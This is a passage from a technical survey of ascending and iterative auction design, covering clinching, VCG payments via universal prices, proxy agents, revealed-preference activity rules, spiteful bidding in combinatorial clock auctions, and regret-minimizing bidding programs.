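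Ausubel shows that this equilibrium disappears if each bidder thinks the other could have any valuation up to some maximum. A bidder might then gain by asking for a second unit, because the other might drop out early. Repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies (those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse) leaves only straightforward bidding. This argument is weaker when the bidders know each other's values well.

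Clinching can raise more than a uniform price when a bidder would reduce its demand under the uniform price. In the three-unit example, clinching raises 14, while a uniform price raises 18 if everyone bids straightforwardly and 6 if A reduces its demand. In another of Ausubel's examples, five spectrum licences are sold. At a uniform price, the largest bidder prefers two licences at $75 million each to three at $85 million each, so the sale raises $375 million. Clinching raises $385 million, even though one licence sells for only $65 million.

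### Credits, debits and parallel auctions

When the goods differ, a rival that drops item b may want it again when item a becomes more expensive, so a bidder can't be sure of keeping what its rivals have given up. Ausubel, in *An Efficient Dynamic Auction for Heterogeneous Commodities* (2006), therefore lets the auctioneer take units back. When rivals' total demand for an item falls by one unit, the auctioneer credits that unit to the bidder and adds the current price to its bill. When their demand rises by one unit, the auctioneer debits the unit and subtracts the current price.

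In Ausubel's illustration, three bidders compete for ten units of one good and eight of another, such as contracts for base-load and peak-load electricity. The table tracks bidder 1's account.

| Prices (base, peak) | Rivals want (base, peak) | Change for bidder 1 | Bill so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 10, 8 | None | 0 |
| 4, 5 | 9, 7 | Credit 1 base and 1 peak | 9 |
| 5, 7 | 8, 5 | Credit 1 base and 2 peak | 28 |
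| 6, 7 | 7, 6 | Credit 1 base, debit 1 peak | 27 |
| 7, 8 | 6, 6 | Credit 1 base | 34 |

Bidder 1 ends up with four base-load and two peak-load contracts. It pays 34, whereas at the final prices it would have paid 44.

When rivals bid straightforwardly, a bidder's bill equals the net value they lose. A straightforward bidder gives up a unit when the price reaches what that unit is worth to it, so each credit adds to the bill the value a rival has just lost, and each debit subtracts the value a rival has just regained. The total therefore depends only on what the rivals had at the start and what they have at the end, not on how prices moved in between.

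Gul and Stacchetti's example illustrates this. Bidder 1 values a at 8, b at 9 and both at 12, while bidder 2 values them at 6, 8 and 14. When a costs 3 and b costs 4, bidder 1 is ready to give up one of the two objects. If it gives up b, the auction credits bidder 2 with b at 4. If it instead gives up a, and then switches from b to a when the prices reach 5 and 6, the auction credits bidder 2 with a at 3, debits a at 5 and credits b at 6, for a total of 3 − 5 + 6 = 4. In both cases bidder 2 pays 4, its VCG payment, although the final price of b is 7.

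However, the bill equals the VCG payment only if the account opens at prices where the rivals' demand exactly matches supply. In the three-unit auction, A and C together want four units at a price of 0, so B would start with a debit of one unit at that price. It would then receive credits at 3 and 6 and pay 9 for a unit worth 7. If B's account opens at 3, where A and C want exactly three units, B pays 6, which is its VCG payment. Clinching avoids the problem by ignoring rivals' demand beyond the supply.

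When the goods differ, a single price path may not pass through the right starting point for every bidder. Ausubel therefore runs several auctions in parallel, one that includes everyone and, for each bidder, one that ignores that bidder's requests. The auctioneer opens bidder i's account at the prices that clear the market without i, then counts credits and debits from there to the prices that clear the full market.

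Straightforward bidding is then an ex post equilibrium with exact VCG payments. For indivisible goods, this result requires gross substitutes. For perfectly divisible goods, it is enough that each additional amount adds less value than the last. Gul and Stacchetti's impossibility result does not apply because the auction uses several price paths.

The practical drawback is that 20 bidders need 21 price paths, and most of a bidder's answers affect only what others pay. Mishra and Parkes (2004), in *Ascending Price Vickrey Auctions For General Valuations*, point out that bidders have no incentive to take part in price paths that don't affect their own payments. The equilibrium still holds because bidders don't lose by answering carefully, but they don't gain either, and working out what they want takes effort. De Vries and colleagues' auction can produce VCG payments for all valuations in a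 similar way, if the auctioneer runs it once for each bidder.

### Prices that still clear the market when a bidder leaves

An auctioneer can also get the information from a single price path by continuing until the prices would still clear the market if any one bidder left. Parkes and Ungar (2002), in *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction*, call these universal competitive equilibrium prices, here termed universal market-clearing prices. Each bidder has its own price for every bundle. Prices clear a market if, at those prices, some allocation both gives every bidder a bundle it most wants and maximizes revenue.

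Let R(N) be the seller's highest possible revenue at the final prices with all bidders present, and R(N∖i) the highest without bidder i. Bidder i pays the final price of its bundle minus a discount of

R(N) − R(N∖i).

This produces VCG payments because, when prices clear a market, the total value equals the bidders' surpluses plus the seller's revenue. Let uⱼ be bidder j's surplus at the final prices, before any discount. The same prices clear the market with and without bidder i, so

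V(N) = Σⱼ uⱼ + R(N)

V(N∖i) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ + R(N∖i).

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V(N) − V(N∖i) = uᵢ + R(N) − R(N∖i).

The left side is bidder i's surplus with VCG payments. The right side is its surplus at the final prices plus the discount.

The following prices are universal in Gul and Stacchetti's example:

| | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for bidder 1 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
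| Prices for bidder 2 | 5 | 7 | 13 |

Bidder 1 has a surplus of 2 from any bundle, and bidder 2 has a surplus of 1. The seller can get 13 by selling a to bidder 1 and b to bidder 2. Without bidder 1, it can still get 13 by selling both objects to bidder 2. Without bidder 2, it can get only 10. Bidder 1 therefore gets no discount and pays 6, while bidder 2 gets a discount of 3 and pays 4.

Gul and Stacchetti's final prices of 6 for a and 7 for b aren't universal. If bidder 2 left, bidder 1 would buy only one object at those prices, leaving the other unsold. The final prices therefore don't show how much bidder 1 would pay to add b to a, which determines bidder 2's VCG payment.

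Parkes and Ungar prove that an auctioneer who knows only the efficient allocation and a set of prices that clears the full market can compute VCG payments if and only if those prices are universal. Mishra and Parkes show that the auctioneer generally needs personal prices for bundles, even under gross substitutes. In this example, no set of item prices is universal, even if each bidder has its own prices.

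A discount can also correct a price that rose above the VCG payment. In Lamy's example with two identical units and four bidders, bidder 1's price reaches 6, but its VCG payment is 4. Bidders 2 and 3 value each unit at 4, and their prices end at 4. The seller's revenue is 6 + 4 = 10 with all four bidders and 8 without bidder 1. The discount is the difference, 2, which lowers bidder 1's payment to 4.

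### iBundle Extend and Adjust

Parkes and Ungar's auction for finding universal prices is called iBundle Extend and Adjust. It builds on iBundle, an earlier auction that stops as soon as the full market clears and charges the final prices. In Mishra and Parkes's version, values are whole numbers and the auction follows these steps:

1. All prices start at 0, and bidders name every bundle they most want at their own current prices.
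2. The auctioneer chooses a market that has not cleared, either the full market or the market without one of the bidders. Among the allocations with the highest revenue in that market, it looks for one that leaves as few bidders as possible unsatisfied.
3. For each unsatisfied bidder, it adds 1 to the price of every bundle that bidder named.
4. When every market clears, the auction ends and the auctioneer subtracts the discounts.

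Mishra and Parkes illustrate the auction with three bidders:

| | a | b | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bidder 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Bidder 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The full market clears in round 7, when bidder 1 can buy a for 2 and bidder 2 can buy b for 2. Bidder 3 faces a price of 4 for the pair and is content to get nothing. The market without bidder 1 hasn't cleared, however. The seller would get more by selling the pair to bidder 3 for 4 than by selling b to bidder 2 for 2, but bidder 2 still wants b.

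The auctioneer therefore raises bidder 2's price for b twice more, to 4. Revenue is now 6 with everyone and 4 if either winner is removed, so each winner gets a discount of 2. Bidder 1 pays 0 and bidder 2 pays 2, which are their VCG payments. If the auction had stopped in round 7, both would have paid 2. Bidder 2's last answers therefore lowered bidder 1's payment but didn't change bidder 2's own.

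The auction leads to VCG payments for any valuations in which adding an item never makes a bundle worth less. Straightforward bidding is an ex post equilibrium if the rules require each bidder's requests to be consistent with some valuation. It isn't a dominant strategy, because a bidder can still react to its rivals' bids while keeping its own requests consistent.

This equilibrium covers cases where ascending prices alone fail, including auctions where a bidder wants items only as a pair. When the bidders-are-substitutes condition holds, the auction needs no extra rounds, because the prices are already universal when the full market clears. De Vries and colleagues' auction requires the stronger submodularity condition because it gives no discounts.

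### The cost of the extra rounds

Parkes's *An Iterative Generalized Vickrey Auction* describes an earlier version of the design, with one phase that finds the allocation and a second that finds the payments. Winners may face no competition in the second phase, so the auctioneer adds simulated rivals to keep their prices rising. In simulations where the auction found the efficient allocation 95 per cent of the time, the first phase took 149 rounds on average and the second took 18. Each round took 0.5 seconds of computing in the first phase and 2.8 seconds in the second, so the second phase added about 12 per cent to the number of rounds but about two thirds to the computing time.

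The second phase also raised the share of valuation information that bidders disclosed from 77 to 83 per cent. The increase is modest, but Lamy objects that a bidder who values its privacy has little reason to answer honestly once the full market has cleared, because its further answers can't change what it wins or pays.

Mishra and Parkes suggest clearing the full market last, so that bidders still have something at stake while they answer the other questions. This order doesn't reduce how much they must disclose. Lamy proves that some such disclosure is unavoidable. An ascending auction that raises prices only for bidders who are currently losing can't reach VCG payments for all valuations, even with discounts at the end.

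Another drawback is the number of prices. With 10 bidders and 20 items, personal bundle prices could require more than 10 million prices. In practice the auctioneer only has to state prices for bundles that attract bids, but there may still be many.

In *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, Lahaie and Lubin (2025) reduce the number by building universal prices from simpler ones. They start with prices that clear each market separately, add a fixed amount for each bidder, and charge the bidder the lowest of the resulting prices for each bundle.

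In Gul and Stacchetti's example, item prices of 6 for a and 7 for b clear the full market, so the pair costs 13. If bidder 1 were alone, prices of 0 would clear the market. Adding a fixed amount of 10 to those prices makes every bundle cost 10 and gives bidder 1 the same surplus of 2 in both markets. Taking the lower of the two prices for each bundle gives bidder 1 prices of 6 for a, 7 for b and 10 for the pair. For bidder 2, the fixed amount is 13, and the resulting prices are 6, 7 and 13. Together, the two bidders' prices are universal and give the same discounts of 0 and 3 as before.

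Under gross substitutes with n bidders and m items, this method needs n(n + m) numbers, or 300 for 10 bidders and 20 items. Each bidder responds to only one price list at a time, so the auction doesn't need parallel price paths.

Lahaie and Lubin tested an ascending version on a simulated auction of loans based on Bank of England data. It took as many rounds as an auction that finds only market-clearing prices, and bidders answered roughly a tenth as many questions as in an auction with several price paths. A version with falling prices typically took 11 per cent more rounds than its simpler counterpart. These designs reduce the work needed to compute VCG payments, but they don't change the equilibrium, which still depends on rules that keep each bidder's requests consistent.

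### Low revenue and collusion

Charging VCG payments solves the free-riding problem in package auctions, but it can leave the seller with low revenue. In the earlier example, two small bidders value separate items at 8 each, and a large bidder values the pair at 10. With VCG payments, each small bidder pays 10 − 8 = 2, and neither can win at a lower price by bidding less. The seller receives 4, although the large bidder would have paid up to 10.

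Higher bids can even reduce revenue. If the first small bidder's value rises to 10, the second one's VCG payment falls to 0, because the first bidder alone could now match the large bidder. Revenue drops from 4 to 2. If both small bidders have values of 10, they pay nothing. Parkes gives a similar example, in which two winners pay a total of 5 while a losing bidder values the same items at 15.

This also allows losing bidders to collude. Suppose the two small bidders value their items at 4 each. If everyone bids honestly, the large bidder wins and pays 8. But if both small bidders bid as though their items were worth 10, they win and pay nothing. Total value falls from 10 to 8, and the seller's revenue from 8 to 0. A small bidder who tried this alone would pay 10 − 4 = 6 for an item worth 4. An ex post equilibrium doesn't prevent this collusion, because it rules out only gains from deviating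 alone.

One bidder can do the same by entering under two names. Someone who values the two items at 4 each would lose to the large bidder if everyone bid truthfully. By bidding 10 for one item under each name, they would get both for free.

These schemes depend on the large bidder wanting the items only as a pair. Ausubel and Milgrom show in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that when items are substitutes for every bidder, losing bidders can't profit from colluding and nobody gains from using several names. Winners may still collude, as in the two-unit auction where both paid nothing. Changes to the rules can also make false names profitable again. Ausubel describes a variant of clinching, meant for bidders who learn about an item's value from each other's bids, in which the price returns to zero whenever a bidder drops out. A bidder could then enter under extra names and have one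 drop out to reset the price.

Lamy proposes giving up VCG payments when they are this low. His auctions also use discounts, but they raise prices only for losing bidders and stop at payments that market-clearing prices can support. No other payments of that kind would make one bidder better off without making another worse off. In the example with values of 8, 8 and 10, the small bidders would pay a total of 10. The seller would no longer lose out, but each small bidder would again want the other to pay more of the total.

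## Proxy agents, activity rules and learning agents

In several of the auctions that charge VCG payments, straightforward bidding is an equilibrium only if every bidder's requests are consistent with some valuation. An auctioneer can enforce this by making bidders use a program that bids for them, or by rejecting requests that contradict earlier ones. Neither method ensures that the valuation is the bidder's true one. Whether a bidder gains from a false valuation depends mostly on how the auction sets payments, but it can also depend on how the programs choose their bids. If the programs learn from experience, a user may gain by lying to them even in a second-price auction.

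### What a proxy agent prevents

A proxy agent takes a bidder's reported valuation and bids straightforwardly based on it in every round. Parkes and Ungar (2000), in *Preventing Strategic Manipulation in Iterative Auctions*, proposed requiring all bidders to use one. Bidders then can't make jump bids, wait until the auction is about to close to bid, or signal with odd bids.

A bidder can still report a false valuation to its proxy agent. In the auction of three units at a single price, A raised its surplus from 6 to 8 by asking for one unit throughout. It can get the same result by telling its agent that a first unit is worth 10 and further units are worth nothing. In Gul and Stacchetti's example, bidder 2 can report that it values only item b. Its agent then asks for b alone, and bidder 2 pays 4 rather than 7.

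If each bidder must report a complete valuation before the first round and can't change it, the auction becomes a direct mechanism. The rounds only calculate an outcome from the reports, and bidders can't react to each other. If the auction charges the VCG payments for the reported valuations, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, although bidding straightforwardly by hand in the same auction might be only an ex post equilibrium.

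Parkes and Ungar rejected this version because bidders would have to work out all their values in advance, which iterative auctions are meant to avoid. Their agents accept partial information and ask for more when they need it. In a single-item auction, a bidder might tell its agent that the item is worth between 6 and 15. The agent bids until the price reaches 6, then asks for a narrower range, which must lie within the first. If the last rival drops out at 5, the bidder never has to work out its value more precisely.

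Parkes and Ungar state that truthful answers are still a dominant strategy if straightforward bidding leads to VCG payments. Their theorem treats each bidder as following one valuation, true or false, throughout the auction. A bidder who answers gradually might instead choose its valuation during the auction. In the earlier example with two licences, Bob planned to say that a second licence was worth 6 or 2 to him, depending on what Alice had said. Either answer is consistent with some valuation, so a proxy agent would accept it. If bidders can observe each other's progress while they refine their reports, truthfulness may therefore be only an ex post equilibrium.

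### Adjusting the final prices

Proxy agents are only a partial solution if the auction's final prices exceed VCG payments. Parkes and Ungar therefore have the auctioneer in iBundle give each winner a discount after the last round. The discount equals the revenue the auctioneer would lose at the final prices without that winner.

In one of their examples, bidder 1 values item a at 30 and has no use for b, while bidder 2 values b at 40 and has no use for a. Bidder 3 values b at 20, the pair at 40 and a alone at nothing. Bidders 1 and 2 should win, and their VCG payments are 0 and 20. Suppose the auction ends with each of them facing a price of 25, while bidder 3's prices equal its values:

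| | Revenue with everyone | Revenue without this winner | Discount | Payment | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 50 | 40, from selling the pair to bidder 3 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Bidder 2 | 50 | 45, from selling a to bidder 1 and b to bidder 3 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

Bidder 1 pays 15 too much and could gain by lying. If it reported that a was worth only 5, it would still win, because 5 + 40 is more than the 40 that bidder 3 offers. Its agent would never bid above 5, so bidder 1 would save at least 10. The lie is risky if bidder 1 doesn't know the other bidders' values. If b were worth only 33 to bidder 2, bidders 1 and 2 would offer at most 5 + 33 = 38 together and lose to bidder 3.

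The adjustment fails for bidder 1 because bidder 2's price stopped at 25, below its value of 40. If bidder 2's price had risen to 40, revenue would have been 65 and the discounts would have been 25 and 20, giving the correct payments of 0 and 20. For this reason, Parkes and Ungar suggested keeping the auction open longer, and they later developed the idea into iBundle Extend and Adjust.

They tested the adjustment on 12 kinds of simulated auction, with 25 trials of each. They added up the differences between actual and VCG payments and divided the sum by the total value of the allocation. When bids rose in small steps, the adjustment reduced this figure only from 6.5 to 5.2 per cent, but it raised the share of auctions with a figure below 2 per cent from 38 to nearly 57 per cent.

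The adjustment worked best when most of the other winners would still have won something if one winner were removed. The remaining gap was larger in auctions where bidders wanted combinations of items and removing one winner would have changed the allocation greatly. The example above has this problem, since bidder 2 would lose b if bidder 1 left.

An auctioneer can use this pattern to test whether the adjusted payments equal VCG payments. They do if the bids are sufficient to work out the best allocation with each winner removed in turn, and every other winner still wins something in that allocation. In the simulations, the test had no false positives, but it identified only 56 per cent of the cases in which payments were approximately right. The simulated bidders were honest, so these figures don't show how much a real bidder could gain by lying. Parkes and Ungar left open how close payments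 must be to VCG payments to prevent most manipulation.

### The ascending proxy auction

In Ausubel and Milgrom's proxy auction, each bidder reports its preferences once to a proxy agent, and the report is binding. In each round, every agent whose bidder is not currently winning makes the bid its bidder would like best among those it hasn't yet made. The auctioneer then accepts the combination of bids with the highest total from all rounds so far, taking at most one bid from each bidder. The auction ends when no agent has a profitable bid left.

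The result is always in the core with respect to the reports, meaning that no group of bidders could offer the seller a deal that the seller would prefer and that would leave everyone in the group at least as well off. This is because, by the end, each agent has made every bid that its bidder likes at least as much as the bidder's final outcome. If such a deal existed, the auctioneer would already have had the bids needed for it and would have accepted them.

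Core outcomes protect the seller from the very low revenue that VCG payments can produce. In the example where a bidder used two names to get a pair of items for free, that bidder would have to pay at least the 10 that the large bidder offers. They value the pair at only 8, so using two names would lose them money. Losing bidders can't profit by colluding either, because they would also have to outbid the winners.

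Truthful reporting isn't always an equilibrium, because core payments can exceed VCG payments. It is an equilibrium when every valuation satisfies gross substitutes. For truthful reporting to be a dominant strategy, the rules must also require every report to satisfy gross substitutes.

To see why, suppose bidder 1 values item a at 8, bidder 2 values item b at 8, and bidder 3 values each item at 5 and the pair at 10. If everyone reports truthfully, bidders 1 and 2 win and pay 5 each. Neither can do better, because a report below 5 would lose. But suppose bidder 3 falsely reports that the items are worth 10 as a pair and nothing separately. Bidder 1 can then report a value of 3 and pay 3, leaving bidder 2 to pay the other 7. Bidder 3 loses the auction in either case, so the false report does not make it worse off.

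Ausubel and Milgrom prove that, whatever the other bidders report, a bidder has a best reply among the target-profit strategies described earlier. A bidder who can gain by misreporting therefore has to choose only one number, the target profit, but needs to know the other bidders' reports to choose it well.

These lies can change the seller's revenue as well as how winners share the cost. In one example, bidders 1 and 2 value items a and b at 2 each, and bidder 3 values item c at 10. Bidder 4 is willing to pay 8 for c together with either a or b. To keep bidder 4 from winning, bidders 1 and 3 must together pay at least 8, and so must bidders 2 and 3. In one equilibrium, bidder 3 pays 8 and bidders 1 and 2 pay nothing. In another, bidder 3 pays 6 and bidders 1 and 2 pay 2 each, which raises the seller's revenue from 8 to 10.

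### Activity rules

Most spectrum auctions let companies choose their own bids in each round. A company might then conceal what it wants until the last rounds, which would make the earlier ones uninformative. An activity rule discourages this by limiting a company's later bids based on its earlier ones.

Under a traditional activity rule, the auctioneer assigns each licence points, often based on the population it covers, and a bidder may never increase the total points of the licences it requests. Ausubel and Baranov (2014), in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, give the example of 100 points for a New York licence and 25 for a Washington licence. They argue that such rules are both too weak and too strong.

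Point-based activity rules are too weak because they permit "parking". A company that wants Washington can bid on New York in early rounds to keep its points, as long as it expects someone else to outbid it.

These activity rules are too strong because they can block straightforward bidding. Suppose a bidder wants only one licence and values New York at 70 and Washington at 60. At prices of 30 and 10, it asks for Washington, for a surplus of 50 rather than 40. When the prices reach 35 and 30, New York becomes the better choice, with a surplus of 35 rather than 30. But the bidder cannot switch, because it has only 25 points left and New York requires 100.

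A revealed-preference rule instead checks whether a bidder's requests could come from one valuation. Suppose a bidder asks for bundle X at prices p and later for bundle Y at prices q. If both requests are straightforward, then

v(X) − p(X) ≥ v(Y) − p(Y)

v(Y) − q(Y) ≥ v(X) − q(X).

Adding the two lines gives

q(Y) − p(Y) ≤ q(X) − p(X).

When a bidder switches bundles, the price of the new bundle must not have risen by more than the price of the old one. For example, suppose a bidder asks for item a when a and b each cost 2, then asks for b when a costs 3 and b costs 5. The first request implies that a is worth at least as much as b, and the second implies that b is worth at least 2 more than a. No valuation is consistent with both requests, but a points rule would allow them if the items had the same number of points.

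Checking requests in pairs isn't enough. In the sequence below, every pair of requests passes the test:

| Round | Price of a | Price of b | Price of c | Request | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | a | a is worth at least 1 more than b |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | b | b is worth at least 1 more than c |
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | c | c is worth at least 1 more than a |

Together, the three requests imply that a is worth at least 3 more than itself. Under a rule that compares only pairs of requests, this bidder would also have to leave the auction if all three prices later reached 8, because every possible request would then contradict an earlier one.

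Ausubel and Baranov therefore propose checking the whole history of requests against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). This rule would reject the request for c in round 3. It is stricter than comparing pairs, but they prove that it always allows truthful bidding and never forces a bidder to drop out. Known algorithms can also carry out the check quickly. This weakens one of Parkes and Ungar's reasons for using proxy agents, which was that detecting and punishing inconsistent bidders seemed to require too much computation.

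Ausubel and Baranov's later paper, *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions* (2020), finds that points work well when goods are identical and reasonably well when they are substitutes. Their criticism of points therefore applies mainly to auctions where some bidders need combinations of goods.

A revealed-preference rule may need exceptions for bidders with limited budgets. Suppose a company values a large package at 30 and a small one at 12, but can spend only 10. It asks for the large package when that costs 8 and the small one costs 2. When the prices rise to 11 and 8, it can afford only the small one. The price of the small package has risen by more, so the rule would reject this honest request. Ausubel and Baranov suggest relaxing the rule to allow for budgets. Another approach is to measure how inconsistent a bidder has been. *The Combinatorial World (of Auctions)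 According to GARP* (2015) presents an algorithm that finds the valuation that comes closest to explaining a set of bids.

Activity rules prevent less strategic behaviour than a binding report does. A bidder commits to a valuation only gradually, so it can still react to its rivals by choosing among the valuations that fit its requests so far. It can also act on a false valuation from the start. A's demand reduction in the three-unit auction would pass any revealed-preference rule.

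### The combinatorial clock auction

Many governments have sold spectrum through a combinatorial clock auction, which combines an activity rule with payments based on VCG. Ausubel, Peter Cramton and Paul Milgrom first presented the design in 2003, and countries including the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia later adopted versions of it. It has two main stages:

1. In the clock stage, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence and bidders say how many they want. Prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply for any type.
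2. In the supplementary round, each bidder can submit sealed bids on as many packages as it likes, within limits that depend on its requests in the clock stage.

The auctioneer then considers the bids from both stages and accepts the combination with the highest total, taking at most one bid from each bidder. (A third stage usually assigns specific frequencies.)

The original proposal used the ascending proxy auction to set payments and revealed preference to limit bids. But Ausubel and Cramton, in *Activity Rules for the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, note that governments tended to rely mostly or entirely on points. Janssen and Karamychev (2013), in *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions*, describe the relative cap, a common limit on bids in the supplementary round. A bidder may bid any amount b for the package it requested in the final clock round. For another package that requires no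 more points, it may bid at most b plus the difference between the two packages' final clock prices. For a larger package, the limit depends on prices in the round when the bidder gave up the points needed for it.

Most versions charge VCG payments if these lie in the core, and otherwise typically charge the core payments closest to them. Charging the closest core payments gives bidders a reason to understate their values. In the earlier example, where two small bidders value separate items at 8 each and a large bidder values the pair at 10, the small bidders must pay at least 10 together, so each pays 5 rather than its VCG payment of 2. If the first small bidder reports 6 instead of 8, the VCG payments become 2 and 4. The closest payments that total 10 are 4 and 6, so the first bidder saves 1. As long as it still wins, it saves half the amount by which it understates its value.

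### Bids that can't win

Even when the auction charges exact VCG payments, a bidder can use losing bids to make a rival pay more. Suppose two identical licences are for sale to two bidders, who each value a first licence at 10 and a second at 4. If both bid truthfully, the clock stops at a price of 4, and each wins one licence, pays 4 and has a surplus of 6.

Now suppose bidder 2 keeps asking for two licences until the price reaches 8, then asks for one. In the supplementary round, it bids 10 for one licence and 17 for both, which the relative cap allows. Bidder 1 has already offered 8 for one licence during the clock stage, so splitting the licences is worth at least 18 to the auctioneer, and bidder 2 knows that its bid of 17 can't win. But this bid raises bidder 1's payment from 4 to 17 − 10 = 7, while bidder 2 still pays 4.

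Bidder 2 gains no money by doing this, so the VCG logic still holds. But a bidder who is indifferent between several bids may choose the one that hurts its rival most, as in the visible-bid auction. Janssen and Karamychev suggest that telecommunications companies might want rivals to pay more because a rival that has spent heavily on licences may find it harder to finance its network, and because managers may look bad if a competitor pays less for similar spectrum.

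*Spiteful bidding and gaming in combinatorial clock auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2016) assumes that a bidder cares first about its own surplus and considers its rivals' payments only to break ties. Even this small change removes the dominant strategy from the VCG mechanism. In the combinatorial clock auction, bidders then bid on packages they don't want and prolong the clock stage, which then reveals less about real demand. The paper explains that the limits on later bids make such behaviour easier, because a bidder can be sure that certain bids above its value won't win.

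Bidder 2 took a risk during the clock stage. If bidder 1 had valued its first licence at only 6, it would have dropped out while bidder 2 was still asking for both. Bidder 2 would then have won both for 10, with a surplus of 4 instead of 6. This risk doesn't arise in Janssen and Karamychev's 2013 example, where bidders know each other's values.

Janssen and Kasberger (2016), in *On the Clock of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, study bidders who prefer to raise each other's costs. They use Jonathan Levin and Andrzej Skrzypacz's model of this auction, in which two bidders divide a single good that they can split in any proportion. When these bidders are very uncertain about each other's values, every equilibrium of the auction is inefficient. The VCG mechanism without a clock stage still has efficient equilibria under the same preferences.

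The clock causes the inefficiency by revealing information about rivals. If it keeps running, a weak bidder learns that its rival is strong. The weak bidder can then raise the rival's payment by bidding high for the whole supply, with little risk of winning too much. To prevent this, a strong bidder cuts its demand towards the end of the clock stage. The activity rule then stops it from expressing its full values in the supplementary round, so the final division may be inefficient.

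Budgets create another opportunity to hurt a rival. In the example with two licences, suppose bidder 2 can spend only 10 and never bids more than that. It then bids 10 for one licence and 10 for both, so bidder 1 pays nothing while bidder 2 still pays 4. To make bidder 1 pay 4 as well, bidder 2 would have to bid more than it can afford for both licences and be confident that this bid would lose. Janssen and Karamychev find that aggressive bidders do well against cautious ones but may have to pay more than their budgets.

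Janssen and Kasberger report that Austria's regulator attributed the high revenue from its 2013 auction partly to bids on very large packages that had little chance of winning but raised other bidders' payments. In 2014, the British regulator Ofcom also discussed the danger of risk-free bids that drive up prices.

### Attempts to fix the auction

One response is to hide information about demand, so that bidders can't be sure which bids will lose. Some observers also expected unsold licences at the end of the clock stage to make such bids too risky. Janssen and Kasberger find that neither is enough to deter them in their model. A bidder can demand the whole supply until the final clock price and then demand half or less, which preserves its right to bid high for the whole supply later. It can infer from how the clock ended that its rival is still active, and so that its own bid for the whole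 supply can't win.

A stricter activity rule wouldn't stop bidder 2 in the example with two licences either. Its clock-stage requests are consistent with a valuation of 10 for one licence and 18 for both, so they satisfy GARP, and its later bid of 17 for both is within that valuation.

Ausubel and Baranov trace the problem to combining strict activity rules with VCG-style payments. If the clock stage ends with every licence in demand, strict rules guarantee each bidder its final clock package. Supplementary bids then affect only what others pay, not who wins, so bidders have little reason to make them accurate. Payments can be too low or too high.

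They propose calculating the most a bidder could have to pay for a package, given the other bids and the activity rule. The auctioneer would reduce the bidder's nominal bid to that amount, which the bidder would pay if it won. Bids in the supplementary round would then mainly decide who wins. Another option is to relax the link between the two stages, so that supplementary bids can change the allocation more easily. But Ausubel and Baranov warn that bidders could then wait until the supplementary round to show what they want, and the clock stage would lose its purpose.

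### Agents that learn how to bid

Proxy agents follow a fixed rule, but companies that compete in thousands of advertising auctions a day may use programs that learn which bids work. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users who each report a value to such a program, which then bids in a long series of auctions for the same kind of item.

Regret is the difference between what a program earned and what it would have earned from the best single bid in hindsight. A program minimizes regret if its average regret per auction shrinks to zero. One common method, multiplicative weights, gives every possible bid a weight and chooses bids at random in proportion to their weights. After each auction, it raises the relative weights of bids that would have done well.

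Kolumbus and Nisan first consider second-price auctions between two such programs, whose users report values of 1 and 0.5. If the programs bid these values, the one with the higher value would always win at a price of 0.5. In simulations, it won almost every auction, but at an average price of about 0.27.

The price is low because the losing program stops learning. The first program soon learns to bid above 0.5, which always wins. Every bid by the second program then earns zero, so its results no longer favour one bid over another, and its bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5. These losing bids set the price. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the average price stays below the second-highest value in the long run.

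A user can exploit this by overstating their value. Suppose the first user's true value is 0.4 and the second's is 0.5. If the first user reports honestly, they always lose. If they report 1, their program wins almost every time at about 0.27, leaving a surplus of about 0.13 per auction, even though the second user values the item more. Very high reports lower the price further, because the first program makes fewer low bids early on and the second has less chance to learn that higher bids can win.

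Bidders in second-price auctions have a dominant strategy, but these programs don't reliably find it. Earlier researchers had shown that learning programs do find it if they all first bid at random for long enough. Kolumbus and Nisan expect the revenue loss to be smaller in real advertising auctions, where many advertisers compete and their values vary.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a user who bids by hand has a reason to bid below their value. But when learning programs bid for users, users do best to report their true values to the programs. Suppose the reports are again 1 and 0.5. If the first program settled on a bid of 0.30, the second could win at 0.31 and earn 0.19 each time, so the second would learn to bid higher. If the first program bid 0.70, it would learn that lower bids also win. The first program's bids therefore settle close to 0.5, the second-highest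 report.

From the users' point of view, the result is a second-price auction. A user with a value of 0.4 who reports 1 wins but pays about 0.5, losing about 0.1 per auction. Learning works better here because the winner's own bid sets the price, so the winner keeps learning from its results.

The theorem for first-price auctions covers two programs that rarely use bids that have done poorly so far, and it assumes that their pattern of bidding settles down. Kolumbus and Nisan's simulations suggest that multiplicative weights does settle down, but other programs that minimize regret could keep prices low. For example, two programs with values of 1 could always match each other's bids, with both bidding 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 a quarter of the time each. The average price would be about 0.46, and neither program could do better with any fixed bid.

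Truthful reporting is also not the best choice when a first-price auction sells two advertising positions. Kolumbus and Nisan simulate two users who each value a click at 1, with the lower position getting half as many clicks as the top one. If both report honestly, the auctioneer receives 31 per cent of the total value. But one user can gain by exaggerating as much as possible, and the other then does best to understate their value somewhat. In that equilibrium, the auctioneer receives 11 per cent.

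*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) proves that when bidding programs can pay each other, a second-price auction for one item is unstable whichever regret-minimizing programs the users choose, because some user will want to offer payments. A losing program earns nothing from the auction, so even a small reward for bidding 0 could lead it to do so, and the winner would then pay the auctioneer less.

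## How people and firms bid in laboratories and spectrum auctions

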